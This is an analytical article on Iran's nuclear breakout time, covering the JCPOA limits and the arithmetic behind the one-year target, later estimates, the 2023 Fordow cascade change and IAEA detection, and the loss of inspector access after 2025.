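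The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed in July 2015 and took effect in January 2016. American negotiators estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months and sought limits that would keep it to at least a year for at least ten years. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, by the former US intelligence official Brewer, calls this a key American objective and one of the deal's main selling points in the United States. The agreement does not mention the one-year target. Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and uranium, and Washington calculated the breakout time that would result. According to an American official's statement in The Iran Primer, experts from the Department of Energy and its laboratories evaluated the technical proposals throughout the talks.

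### The limits

The official text of Iran's commitments is the European External Action Service's *Annex I*. Most of the starting figures in the table come from the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the parties' April 2015 framework. The rest come from *Uranium*.

| | Before | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104, all first-generation | 10 years at Natanz, 15 at Fordow |
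| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 9,900 | 5,060, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Stock of LEU | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg of hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | nearly 20% until the interim deal | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Fordow | about 3,000 centrifuges | no enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Second-generation centrifuges at Natanz | about 1,000 | in storage | 10 years |

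Iran had to remove its surplus centrifuges and the equipment that served them, and store both at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. It could take first-generation machines out of storage only to replace broken ones. It had to dilute any LEU above 300 kg to the natural level or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. It could test small numbers of a few advanced models but could not keep the enriched uranium. It could not start manufacturing its two most advanced models until the end of the eighth year, and at first had to make them without rotors, the part that spins. Iran carried out the initial reductions. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors verified that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and eliminated 98% of its uranium stock.

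### How the limits add up to a year

*Coming Up Short*, a newsletter post on Iranian breakout scenarios, works through the breakout calculation month by month. The post acknowledges that its model is crude, but the model is simple enough to show what accounts for the breakout time.

Suppose Iran decides to break out when it is exactly at its limits of 300 kg of LEU and 5,000 SWU a year of capacity. The post uses a figure of 1,000 kg of LEU as feed for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, so Iran first has to make another 700 kg, at 4.7 SWU per kilogram. Meanwhile, technicians bring about 340 first-generation machines back from storage each month, and each machine adds 1 SWU a year. The table uses these figures and assumes that each month's new machines start work the following month.

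| Month | Capacity in use (SWU a year) | LEU at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 390 kg |
| 2 | 5,340 | 480 kg |
| 3 | 5,680 | 580 kg |
| 4 | 6,020 | 690 kg |
| 5 | 6,360 | 800 kg |
| 6 | 6,700 | 920 kg |
| 7 | 7,040 | 1,050 kg |

Iran passes 1,000 kg of LEU in the seventh month. Enriching it to weapons grade takes another 1,000 SWU, which the enlarged plant can do in a little under two months, so the total is about nine months. (The work comes to 40 SWU per kilogram of product, less than the 54 in the earlier example, because the post assumes Iran would leave more U-235 in the tails to save time.) Rebuilding the cascades for this step would take more time, which "with some hand-waving" brings the total closer to a year.

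The post probably slightly understates the length of the first stage. The agreement allowed 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains only 203 kg of uranium, while the 1,000 kg requirement is for uranium alone. Starting from 203 kg, Iran would reach 1,000 kg in the eighth month.

Reinstalling machines twice as fast would shorten Iran's breakout time by only about a month, because most of the LEU comes from machines that were already running. The requirement to remove the surplus machines has a much larger effect. At 340 a month, Iran would need more than three years to reinstall all 13,000. If it had only switched them off and could restart them together, the same arithmetic gives a breakout time of about three months.

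### Why the stock cap matters so much

At 3.67% enrichment, the permitted 203 kg of uranium contains about 7.4 kg of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran could not get a bomb's worth of material from that stock however long it enriched it. It would first have to make more LEU, which is most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium. The limit on enrichment level supports the limit on quantity, because the same 300 kg of hexafluoride at 20% would contain about 40 kg of U-235, more than one significant quantity.

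Using the post's figures, but leaving out reinstallation and rebuilding, one can compare the effect of each limit separately:

| | Ample LEU | 300 kg of LEU |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 machines | 3 weeks | 2.9 months |
| 5,000 machines | 2.4 months | 10 months |

Cutting the number of centrifuges reduces capacity by a factor of 3.6, while the stock cap increases the remaining work by a factor of 4.3. Either limit alone leaves breakout time under three months, but together they raise it to ten months. The table gives three weeks for a plant with neither limit, far less than the official estimate of two to three months, so it is better for comparing limits than for predicting breakout times.

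The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks Iran's program, found a similar contrast using different assumptions. It calculated that 5,060 centrifuges would need a year to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, but only 2.9 months if Iran had enough low-enriched uranium in stock.

The stock cap has a weakness in that Iran had to keep giving up material, because a working plant makes more LEU every day, whereas centrifuges stay in storage unless somebody moves them. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, raised this problem during the talks. It cited Albright's warning that Iran would probably start a breakout by feigning problems at its conversion plant or delays in shipping. At 5,000 SWU a year, Natanz would make about 90 kg of LEU a month, so a three-month stall would add around 270 kg. The whole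 breakout would take just as long, but other governments might spend the first three months arguing over whether the delay was genuine.

FPRI also objected to letting Iran convert its surplus LEU to oxide, because Iran could reverse the conversion within months. The final agreement largely dealt with this by counting LEU in other chemical forms toward the 300 kg limit, except for reactor fuel that would be hard to convert back.

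### What the year was for

President Obama explained the purpose of the one-year target in an April 2015 interview reported by BTPM (2015), a public broadcaster. If Iran broke the deal, expelled the inspectors and went for a bomb, he said, "we'd have over a year to respond". Governments would need that time to confirm what was happening, agree on what to do, and apply sanctions or prepare military action. By Heinonen's estimates, confirming a concealed violation with two rounds of environmental samples could take about three months. A breakout that took two to three months would be over by then, but one that took a year would leave governments about nine months to respond.

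The Arms Control Association says the realistic aim was to make breakout more difficult and less attractive, since no agreement could make it impossible. A government has a strong reason not to attempt breakout if it expects to be caught before most of the work is done.

This argument supports a long breakout time, but not 12 months specifically. Brewer sees "nothing magical" in the figure. He thinks that with the agreement's monitoring in place, the United States would almost certainly detect an attempt and have time to respond even if breakout took only months. Jones had called six months an eternity in diplomacy. But supporters presented the 12 months as the measure of the deal's success, and the Arms Control Association says critics attacked the deal for achieving "only" that, and only for a decade. The exact number therefore had a political importance that its technical basis hardly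 justified.

### Which machines Iran would use

The official estimate assumed that Iran would bring only first-generation machines out of storage. On that assumption, ISIS calculated a breakout time of 12.4 months for January 2016, almost the same as the government's figure. When it added the 1,000 second-generation machines, the result fell to seven or eight months.

Each of the thousand machines does about 3.6 SWU a year, so together they would add more than 70% to the capacity that the agreement left running. In the month-by-month account above, reinstalling them over the first three months would bring Iran to 1,000 kg of LEU in about five months instead of seven. ISIS reports that senior Energy Department officials, and later French officials, told one of its analysts about the assumption, but that advocates of the deal did not welcome public discussion of it.

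The assumption was reasonable at the time. Iran had installed the second-generation machines in the main plant at Natanz but had never fed uranium into them there. Brewer explains that Iran had so little experience with advanced models that it would probably have relied on the machines it knew. But the estimate also depended on slow reinstallation. Albright (2014) had warned in *Testimony of David Albright before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* that it could be difficult in practice to store equipment so that reinstalling it would take six to 12 months.

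The Washington Institute also estimated seven or eight months, but it did so by assuming that the first-generation machines worked better than the government thought. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization had said in August 2014 that they yielded "less than 2" SWU in practice. The institute presumed that he was counting in hexafluoride and converted the figure to 1.3 SWU. This objection is weaker because it depends on a guess about units and treats an upper bound as an estimate. Inspection data had indicated about 0.75 to 1 SWU, with occasional slightly higher readings. The agreement also required a procedure for measuring performance, and according to *Uranium*, a significant improvement would have put Iran over its capacity limit.

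*Uranium* also reports that some outside experts think Iran could shorten the one-year breakout time by a few months or more by combining several such measures, including rebuilding its cascades and exceeding the stock cap. It responds that Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium and could not be confident of any precise schedule. That uncertainty might well deter Iran from trying, but it does not make the 12-month estimate more accurate.

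The Wisconsin Project's one-year estimate offers little independent support for the official figure. It assumes no LEU at the start, no reinstallation, and a bomb with only 16 kg of finished metal. The first two assumptions lengthen the time and the third shortens it, so the two figures match partly by coincidence.

### After the tenth year

The limit on centrifuges in operation was due to end in January 2026, ten years after the agreement took effect. Obama acknowledged in the same 2015 NPR interview that a "more relevant fear" was that by years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, cited this as a sign of the plan's weakness.

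The State Department then said that Obama had been describing a future without a deal, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment* (2015). That explanation fits the transcript poorly, because the interviewer had just asked what would happen once the deal expired. Obama also spoke of securing a one-year breakout time for "13, 14, 15 years", while the White House promised at least ten in its summary.

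Iran's plan for the later years was confidential, but the Associated Press obtained a copy. After reading it, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would be four months by year 13, rather than the six months it had estimated a year earlier. The Arms Control Association had expected the limits on advanced machines to keep total capacity unchanged from year 11 to year 13. But according to *Uranium*, the plan was for Iran to replace its 5,060 old machines with a few thousand that are each three to five times as powerful. This is hard to reconcile with constant capacity, which would have allowed only about 1,000 to 1,700 of the new machines.

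In *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*, Rademaker asked why a year of breakout time, if it was so important in 2015, should stop being important after 10 to 15 years. Defenders of the agreement could point out that the limits on low-enriched uranium and enrichment level would last until 2031, which would slow the decline. Even so, *Uranium* projected that breakout time would fall by year 15 to anywhere from a few weeks to two or three months.

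The better argument for the agreement was that without it, Iran could have expanded its program immediately and might have reached a breakout time of weeks or days much sooner. This is a good reason to accept a temporary delay, provided governments use the time to change Iran's incentives or negotiate a successor agreement. It does not answer Rademaker's objection if a year is the minimum needed for safety.

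### What the year left out

The one-year estimate covered only declared plants, although US officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. To guard against secret plants, the agreement let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium ore for 25 years and its production of key rotor parts for 20. A secret plant would therefore have needed separate supplies of uranium and centrifuges.

The IAEA could also request access to undeclared sites. Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle a request. If they failed, a commission of the agreement's parties had seven more days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes out of eight, and Iran then had three days to carry it out. The whole process could take 24 days, which is short compared with the one-year target but would be a large part of the breakout time of a secret plant that already had LEU.

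ISIS identified a gap in how centrifuges were monitored. Before the agreement, Iran had prepared a hall for about 3,000 second-generation centrifuges but installed only 1,000, and the IAEA never established how many Iran had made. ISIS estimated in 2020 that a secret plant with 3,000 of these centrifuges, using LEU from elsewhere, could break out in about 3.1 months. The agreement required Iran to declare its existing rotor parts and let inspectors count them, but they could count only the parts that Iran showed them or that they found themselves.

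Lincy and Milhollin (2025) write in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* that no country has ever diverted inspected material or plants and raced for a bomb. They attribute this to the risk of early detection and attack. If they are right, a long breakout time at declared plants is useful mainly because it keeps diversion unattractive, and governments still need other defenses against secret plants.

### The decline from 2018 to 2025

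The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran kept to its limits for about another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 months.

Iran broke the stockpile cap first. On July 1, 2019, the IAEA reported that the stockpile held 205 kg of uranium, above the limit of 202.8 kg. A week later, the agency reported enrichment up to 4.5%. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and in January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges.

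By February 19, 2020, the stock had grown to 1,021 kg. Iran had taken between seven and eight months to reach about the same total as in the hypothetical breakout above, although 268 kg of this was enriched to less than 2% and was of little use. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran notified the IAEA before each step and said it would reverse course if the other parties eased sanctions. A year's warning of a sudden breakout was of limited use against a gradual expansion that Iran announced in advance and presented as bargaining.

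ISIS now estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The main uncertainty was the average enrichment of the LEU. If it was near 4.5%, Iran already had enough feed for one bomb, but if it was 3.5%, Iran would have to make slightly more. The longer estimate also included about three weeks of set-up time that the shorter one left out.

Comparing the 2020 estimate of 3.8 months with the original 12.4 exaggerates how much Iran's program had changed. The 2020 estimate assumed that Iran would reinstall its second-generation machines. Under the same assumption, breakout time in January 2016 would have been seven to eight months, so more than half of the apparent decline comes from the change of assumption.

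The new assumption soon became much easier to defend, because Iran began enriching with second-generation machines in the main plant at Natanz in November 2020 and later added more advanced models. Brewer argued in 2021 that Iran would keep the confidence it had gained in using these machines even if they were removed. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that a return to the agreement's limits would lengthen breakout time, but to less than a year.

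JINSA, a pro-Israel research group in Washington, argued in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022) that returning to the original terms would let Iran store its advanced centrifuges and quickly redeploy them.

*Coming Up Short* estimates the effect by repeating its calculation with Iran's 2025 installation rate of about 1,000 machines a month and an output of 6 SWU each. Under the 2015 limits, Iran would then have 1,000 kg of LEU in just over three months and enough weapons-grade uranium in four to five. Even if it started with no centrifuges installed and no enriched uranium, it would need six to seven months. These results assume that Iran has thousands of machines ready to install, which is uncertain. If it had to manufacture them first, it would need longer.

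### The 60% stock and the meaning of "zero"

Iran started making 20% enriched uranium again in January 2021 and 60% enriched uranium that April. The higher enrichment level mattered more than the number of centrifuges, because over 90% of the work of reaching weapons grade was already done. The table gives the main estimates from these years, but they are not all for the same amount of material.

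| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | ISIS | 3.8 months |
| June 2020 | Arms Control Association | 3 to 6 months |
| March 2022 | State Department official, in Congressional Research Service | as little as one week |
| June 2022 | Albright and Burkhard | "zero", but a few weeks to reach 90% |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency, in Congressional Research Service | probably less than one week |
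| June 2025 | Lincy and Milhollin | about a week for five bombs |

By June 2022, Iran had 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, having just passed the 41.7 kg that makes a significant quantity at that level. Albright and Burkhard declared that month that Iran's breakout time was zero. They were counting 60% uranium as bomb material, so "zero" did not mean that Iran had a weapon or any weapons-grade uranium.

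The label also departed from ISIS's own 2020 definition of breakout as the time needed to produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. By that definition, ISIS's June 2022 estimate was a few weeks, using only a few of Iran's advanced cascades. This was longer than the State Department's estimate of one week, even though ISIS's headline sounded more alarming. Albright and Burkhard also argued that another agreement would be a short-term fix, since Iran could quickly rebuild whatever it took apart.

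US officials put Iran's breakout time above zero. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, told Congress that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, according to International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*. Lincy and Milhollin agree that Iran could have used 60% enriched uranium directly, in a simple design like the Hiroshima bomb. But such a weapon would be larger and heavier, and they think Iran was unlikely to choose it when it could reach 90% so quickly. Describing the breakout time as zero is therefore accurate as a warning that the material could be used in a bomb, but misleading as an estimate of breakout time.

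The stock of 60% uranium kept growing, and by May 17, 2025, the IAEA estimated it at 408.6 kg, more than nine times the amount in June 2022 and close to ten significant quantities. The agency estimates that 440.9 kg remained in Iran after the strikes of June 2025. In late 2024, the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for five or six bombs in less than two weeks.

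Lincy and Milhollin published their estimate on June 11, 2025, just before the Israeli strikes began. They assumed that each bomb requires 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium before manufacturing losses and that the centrifuges run continuously at their expected output. They estimated that the plants at Natanz and Fordow could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in less than a day. Preparing the equipment would probably take longer than the enrichment, so adding or removing some centrifuges would hardly change the breakout time. The frequency of inspections mattered more, and the IAEA no longer had daily access to either plant.

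## Fordow in 2023 and the detection of changed cascades

By January 2023, Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium had cut its breakout time to days or weeks, so it mattered how soon inspectors would notice a change at a declared plant. That month, Iran altered the connections between two cascades at Fordow without telling the IAEA, and inspectors discovered the change five days later. The first account is the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), a two-page report to the agency's Board of Governors dated February 1. Later reports under the same title follow the case until September.

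### What the inspectors found

Iran openly produced highly enriched uranium at Fordow. In November 2022 it told the IAEA that two cascades of advanced centrifuges there would start producing uranium enriched to 60%, and it described how it would connect them. Inspectors confirmed on November 22 that the cascades matched the description. The IAEA also reminded Iran that it had to report any change to the plant's design in advance, and said it would inspect Fordow more often.

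On January 21, 2023, the IAEA carried out an unannounced inspection, which it can do within two hours of notifying the operator. The two cascades were still producing uranium enriched to 60%, but their connections were "substantially different" from the declared ones. Iran then said it had made the change on January 16, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day.

The IAEA wrote to Iran on January 23 that its failure to declare the change beforehand was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement. In March the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) used the firmer phrase "contrary to Iran's obligations". The agency's February 1 report gives January 25 as the date Iran supplied the corrected design information, while later reports give February 25. The earlier date can't be a mistake for the later one, because the agency wrote the first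 report before February 25, so Iran may have submitted two versions.

On January 22, during a monthly check of the plant's uranium, inspectors took environmental samples at the product sampling point. The laboratory found particles containing up to 83.7% U-235, well above the declared 60% and not far below weapons grade.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 16 | Iran changes the connections | 0 |
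| January 21 | Inspectors find the change | 5 |
| January 22 | Inspectors take environmental samples | 6 |
| February 1 | IAEA sends its first written report to the Board | 16 |
| February 20 | Iran offers an explanation for the particles | 35 |
| February 26 | Inspectors sample the product itself | 41 |
| March 30 | IAEA tells Iran it has no further questions for now | 73 |
| June 6 | Inspectors verify that Iran has gone back to the earlier connections | 141 |

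### Iran's explanation

In its letter of February 20, Iran attributed the particles to "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels". It said these might have occurred in November 2022, when it was starting to produce 60% enriched uranium, or while operators were replacing a feed cylinder.

Neither possibility involves the change of January 16. The IAEA's reports do not establish that the new connections produced the particles, although inspectors took the samples only a day after they discovered the change. An environmental sample shows what has been in a plant but not when, so the particles could have been there since November.

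Inspectors also could not tell from the particles how much uranium had reached that level. To find out, they took samples on February 26 from the cylinder that had been collecting Fordow's 60% product since November. By February 28 the IAEA could report that the contents were still enriched to no more than 60%.

That result rules out a large quantity of near-weapons-grade uranium in the cylinder, but not a small one, because the gas mixes. Adding one kilogram at 83.7% to 18 kg at 58% would raise the average only to about 59.4%. The test was therefore consistent with the kind of short fluctuation Iran described, but could not prove that it had happened.

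The total amount of material was also small. By mid-February, Fordow had produced 19.2 kg of hexafluoride enriched to 60% since production began in November, which contained about 13 kg of uranium and at most 7.8 kg of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Iran's whole stock at that level was 87.5 kg of uranium, slightly more than two significant quantities.

Iran supplied operating data at several meetings between February 22 and March 19, and the IAEA compared them with its own measurements. According to its May 31 report, the agency wrote to Iran on March 30 that the information was "not inconsistent" with the explanation and that it had no further questions "at that stage". It had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60% at Fordow. But the agency said it needed to complete the plant's annual inventory check, which inspectors carried out in late April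 and early May, before it could confirm that nobody had diverted material.

By September, the IAEA was writing that it had "accepted" the explanation. The initial results of the inventory evaluation showed no indication of diversion.

"Not inconsistent" means that the data fitted Iran's account, but they may also have fitted a brief, deliberate test. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told reporters in March that determining Iran's intentions was not the agency's job, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency*. The American ambassador to the agency told the Board that the activities at Fordow raised tension "whether intentional or inadvertent".

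France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) still listed the particles among Iran's "particularly concerning actions" in *Safeguards agreement with Iran*, their joint statement to the next Board meeting. They called the enrichment level "grossly inconsistent" with what Iran had declared. This was true of the particles, but the E3 didn't address the evidence from the cylinder or the operating data.

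### How safeguards work at an enrichment plant

The IAEA's basic method is accounting. The operator records all the uranium that enters and leaves the plant, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. At the end of each accounting period, they calculate a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors use statistics to decide whether a difference is large enough to matter. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives 90% as a "high" probability of detecting a diversion and 20% as a "low" one. It usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

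Accounting is good at revealing missing uranium, but none was missing at Fordow. An operator can change the connections between cascades, or enrich to a higher level than declared, without removing any uranium from the building or the records. The accounts in Iran were also incomplete because, since February 2021, inspectors had been able to measure the product only after the operator removed it from the cascades, and they relied on Iran's estimates for the rest.

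Inspectors discovered the change at Fordow when they compared the plant with its declared design and saw that the connections were different. A state describes each plant in a questionnaire, and inspectors visit before the plant opens and throughout its life to verify the description. The IAEA classes an unreported design change as a possible "anomaly", along with a broken seal or a refusal to let inspectors in.

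States have to report design changes in advance because the IAEA uses the design to plan its work. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, design information helps the agency decide where to take measurements and which equipment is essential to a plant's declared operation. If the operator rearranges the plant, existing instruments or sampling points may no longer cover the important material. Advance notice from Iran would have given inspectors time to adjust before production resumed.

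Seals and cameras are most useful for uranium that is supposed to stay in place. In mid-February 2023, about 70 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, four fifths of the stock, was stored at a fuel fabrication plant under what the IAEA calls containment and surveillance, meaning seals and cameras. Iran would have had to remove this uranium from storage to use it in a breakout, which would have given inspectors a second chance to detect the breakout, separate from anything they saw in the cascades.

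The agency had already lost many other instruments. In June 2022 Iran had it remove 27 cameras installed for the 2015 agreement, including those that watched the workshops making centrifuge parts. It also had to remove the online enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant. Such a monitor measures the uranium as it moves through the plant, so it can reveal a change between inspections. Without one, inspectors have to wait for their own samples.

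Fordow had no such monitor in January 2023. By the time Grossi addressed the Board on June 5, the IAEA had installed enrichment monitors there and at the Natanz pilot plant for the first time. He said they would help the agency detect variations more quickly. A monitor might have recorded whatever produced the 83.7% particles, when it happened and how long it lasted. Instead, the agency had to reconstruct the event from dust and from records that Iran supplied.

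Environmental sampling is sensitive but slower. Inspectors wipe surfaces and send the cloths to laboratories that can measure individual particles, so an operator would have to remove almost every trace to avoid detection. Iran replied on February 20 to the result from the January 22 samples, so the analysis took at most 29 days. This is shorter than the two months Heinonen assumed in 2015 but longer than several estimates of Iran's breakout time.

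Inspectors can use these methods only if they can get into the plant, and surprise visits are harder for an operator to plan around. Iran no longer allowed the daily access on request that the 2015 agreement had provided, although the IAEA still had regular access to Fordow. After the discovery, the agency asked for more frequent and intensive inspections, and on February 23 Iran agreed. Grossi described this as a 50% increase in inspections at Fordow.

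### The timeliness goals

The IAEA cannot keep inspectors at every plant every day, so it plans visits around "timeliness detection goals", its target times for detecting that a state has diverted a significant quantity. Its 2001 glossary sets the goal at one month for HEU that has not been in a reactor and one year for LEU. These goals apply where a state has no additional protocol (an agreement giving inspectors wider access) in force, or where the agency has not concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. The agency has since moved toward inspection plans tailored to each state, so the goals are better treated as a baseline than as Fordow's actual schedule.

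The goals are based on the agency's conversion times, which are one to three weeks for pure HEU compounds and three to 12 months for uranium below 20% enrichment. The second estimate has to include the time for enrichment, so it can be compared with breakout time plus the time for metalwork.

Natanz was already at the short end of that range in 2013. Enriching its 3.5% LEU to weapons grade would have taken about eight to ten weeks, and one to three weeks of metalwork would have brought the total to nine to 13 weeks. The goal of one year corresponds to the long end of the range. If inspectors had visited only often enough to meet that goal, Iran could have finished a breakout more than nine months before they were due to detect it.

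| | Main material | Timeliness goal | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, late 2013 | 3.5% LEU | one year | about 8 to 10 weeks |
| Under the 2015 agreement | LEU, within the 300 kg cap | one year | about 12 months by the official estimate |
| Iran, 2022–2023 | uranium enriched to 60% | one month | one week to 12 days by US officials' estimates |

The goals were close to breakout time only while the 2015 agreement was in force, and that agreement also gave inspectors daily access, far more than the LEU goal required. Once Iran had uranium enriched to 60%, the stricter one-month goal applied, but breakout time was by then even shorter. Inspectors who met that goal exactly could have arrived after Iran had made enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs.

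The agency designed the goals to schedule routine inspections in many countries on a limited budget, and chose them mainly with the removal of declared material in mind, so this doesn't show that they are a mistake. A state with a large stock of 60% enriched uranium and thousands of working centrifuges needs much closer attention than those intervals provide. Inspectors were visiting Fordow far more often than once a month.

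### Detection, confirmation and response

Inspections can help stop a breakout only if the following holds:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time

Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Confirmation means establishing that this is a real violation and not a faulty instrument, a misunderstanding or an accident. The response includes whatever other governments do to stop it, from diplomatic pressure to military action. Since breakout time starts with the state's decision, any preparation that inspectors can't see also uses up part of it.

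Fordow provides real figures for the first two. Detection took five days. Confirmation that the cylinder contained nothing above 60% came 43 days after the change, and the IAEA's letter saying it had no further questions came after 73 days. The Board discussed the case in early March, about seven weeks after the change.

If the breakout time had been 12 months, as the 2015 agreement aimed for, governments would have had more than nine months left to act after a 73-day investigation. If it had been ten weeks, as at Natanz in 2013, the breakout would have ended three days before the letter. If it had been 12 days, the figure a Pentagon official gave to Congress, governments would have had one week left after the inspectors' discovery, and the breakout would have ended four days before the first written report reached the Board.

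These comparisons probably make the system look slower than it would be in an emergency. The IAEA was investigating an unreported change and some stray particles, and had no evidence of a race for a bomb. A real breakout would have been harder to mistake for an accident, because Iran would have had to take its 60% stock out of storage and feed it into the cascades. The director general could also have alerted governments immediately, without first writing a report. But even if the Board needed only one or two weeks to act on an open violation, as Heinonen estimates, five days for detection would bring the total to 12 to 19 days. The whole 12-day breakout time would pass before any government had carried out a response.

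### Two readings of the five days

The IAEA's reports support both a favorable and a critical reading of the case. On February 28, the agency wrote that the events showed its ability "to detect and report in a timely manner" changes at Iran's plants. Four weeks earlier, it had warned that Iran's failure to give notice undermined the agency's ability to apply effective safeguards at Fordow.

Good evidence supports the favorable reading. At the plant's average rate since November, Fordow would have made less than a kilogram of 60% uranium in the five days before the inspection, about 2% of a significant quantity. Iran itself gave the date of the change, but the agency did not have to rely entirely on Iran's word. If the inspectors who visited on January 16 had checked the connections, the change could have gone unnoticed for at most five days. Iran also had to accept more inspections afterward,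 and by June it had restored the earlier connections.

Critics mainly object that the agency learned of the change from a visit rather than from Iran. The E3's *Non proliferation treaty safeguards agreement with Iran* (2023) calls it "all the more concerning" that Iran acted immediately after inspectors left. The timing fits an attempt to gain as much time as possible before the next visit, but the operator may also have simply waited for the inspectors to leave. The IAEA did not say which explanation was correct.

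Even without the surprise visit, inspectors would also have been in the plant within six days of the change, because the monthly check took place on January 22, the day after the discovery. If Iran had made the change just after a monthly check and there had been no unannounced inspections, it might have gone unnoticed for about a month. The best argument for unannounced inspections is that a state that knows the schedule can time a change to avoid detection for as long as possible.

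The favorable reading is right that inspectors are good at detecting changes at a declared plant, at least when they visit every few days and know what they should find. The case is less reassuring about a breakout, because the change at Fordow involved two cascades and little material. ISIS estimated in June 2022 that a few advanced cascades fed from the 60% stock could reach weapons grade within weeks. Even if inspectors had discovered a breakout as quickly as they discovered the change at Fordow, governments could have had very little time to respond.

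More frequent visits and continuous monitors reduce the time to detect a breakout, and good records reduce the time to confirm it, but governments still need as long to agree on a response. When breakout time is 12 days, cutting detection from five days to one gains four days, while a smaller stock of enriched uranium can add weeks or months to the breakout time. From June 2023, Iran cut its production of 60% uranium by about two thirds, but its stock at that level in hexafluoride form still grew from 114.1 kg of uranium in May to 121.6 kg in August. The cut slowed growth in the number of bombs Iran could make, but it did not lengthen the time Iran needed to make the first one.

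## Iran since June 2025

Analysts calculated Iran's breakout time from its centrifuge capacity and uranium stock, using figures from the IAEA's inspection reports. On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants and the inspectors stopped work. The method is still valid, but analysts no longer have current public figures for either input.

### Two wars and the loss of access

Israel's attacks continued until June 24, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Together, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

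Iran later restored some access. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant at the end of August 2025. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site, including the bombed ones. Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement and formally ended it in November, after the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution that Iran objected to, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Even so, the IAEA reported in February 2026 that inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. Iran had not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

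The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. Satellite images from early March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. Since then inspectors have worked only at Bushehr, beginning with a visit on June 1–3 (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). FDD (2026), a Washington research group, says Bushehr is an exception because Russia insists on the inspections. Bushehr has no centrifuges, so inspectors learn almost nothing about breakout time there.

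The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium stock is for June 13, 2025, the day the attacks began. It lists 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, 184.1 kg at 20%, 6,024.4 kg at 5% and 2,391.1 kg at 2%, all as hexafluoride and measured by the mass of uranium. The 60% uranium amounts to more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg partly from the plants' past operating records.

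### What the IAEA can no longer verify

In its quarterly report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA wrote that it could not confirm that all of Iran's declared nuclear material was still in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Inspectors had by then been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months. The agency aims to check such material about once a month.

The agency did not accuse Iran of diverting anything, as the Iranian news site Tabnak points out in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which gives the report's text in Persian. This offers little reassurance, because the agency would have to write the same thing whether the uranium was still in its containers or already in a hidden plant.

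The agency knows even less about the centrifuges than about the uranium. If inspectors found the 60% uranium, they could weigh it and compare the result with a good figure from June 2025. They have no such figure for centrifuges, because in February 2021 they lost access to the workshops that make them. Even a complete search of the bombed plants would show only how many of the known machines survived. According to Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's website on Iran, if Iran had secretly made 10% more advanced centrifuges than it installed at declared plants, it would have had more than 1,300 in storage by May 2025. The 10% is an assumption that inspectors cannot confirm or rule out.

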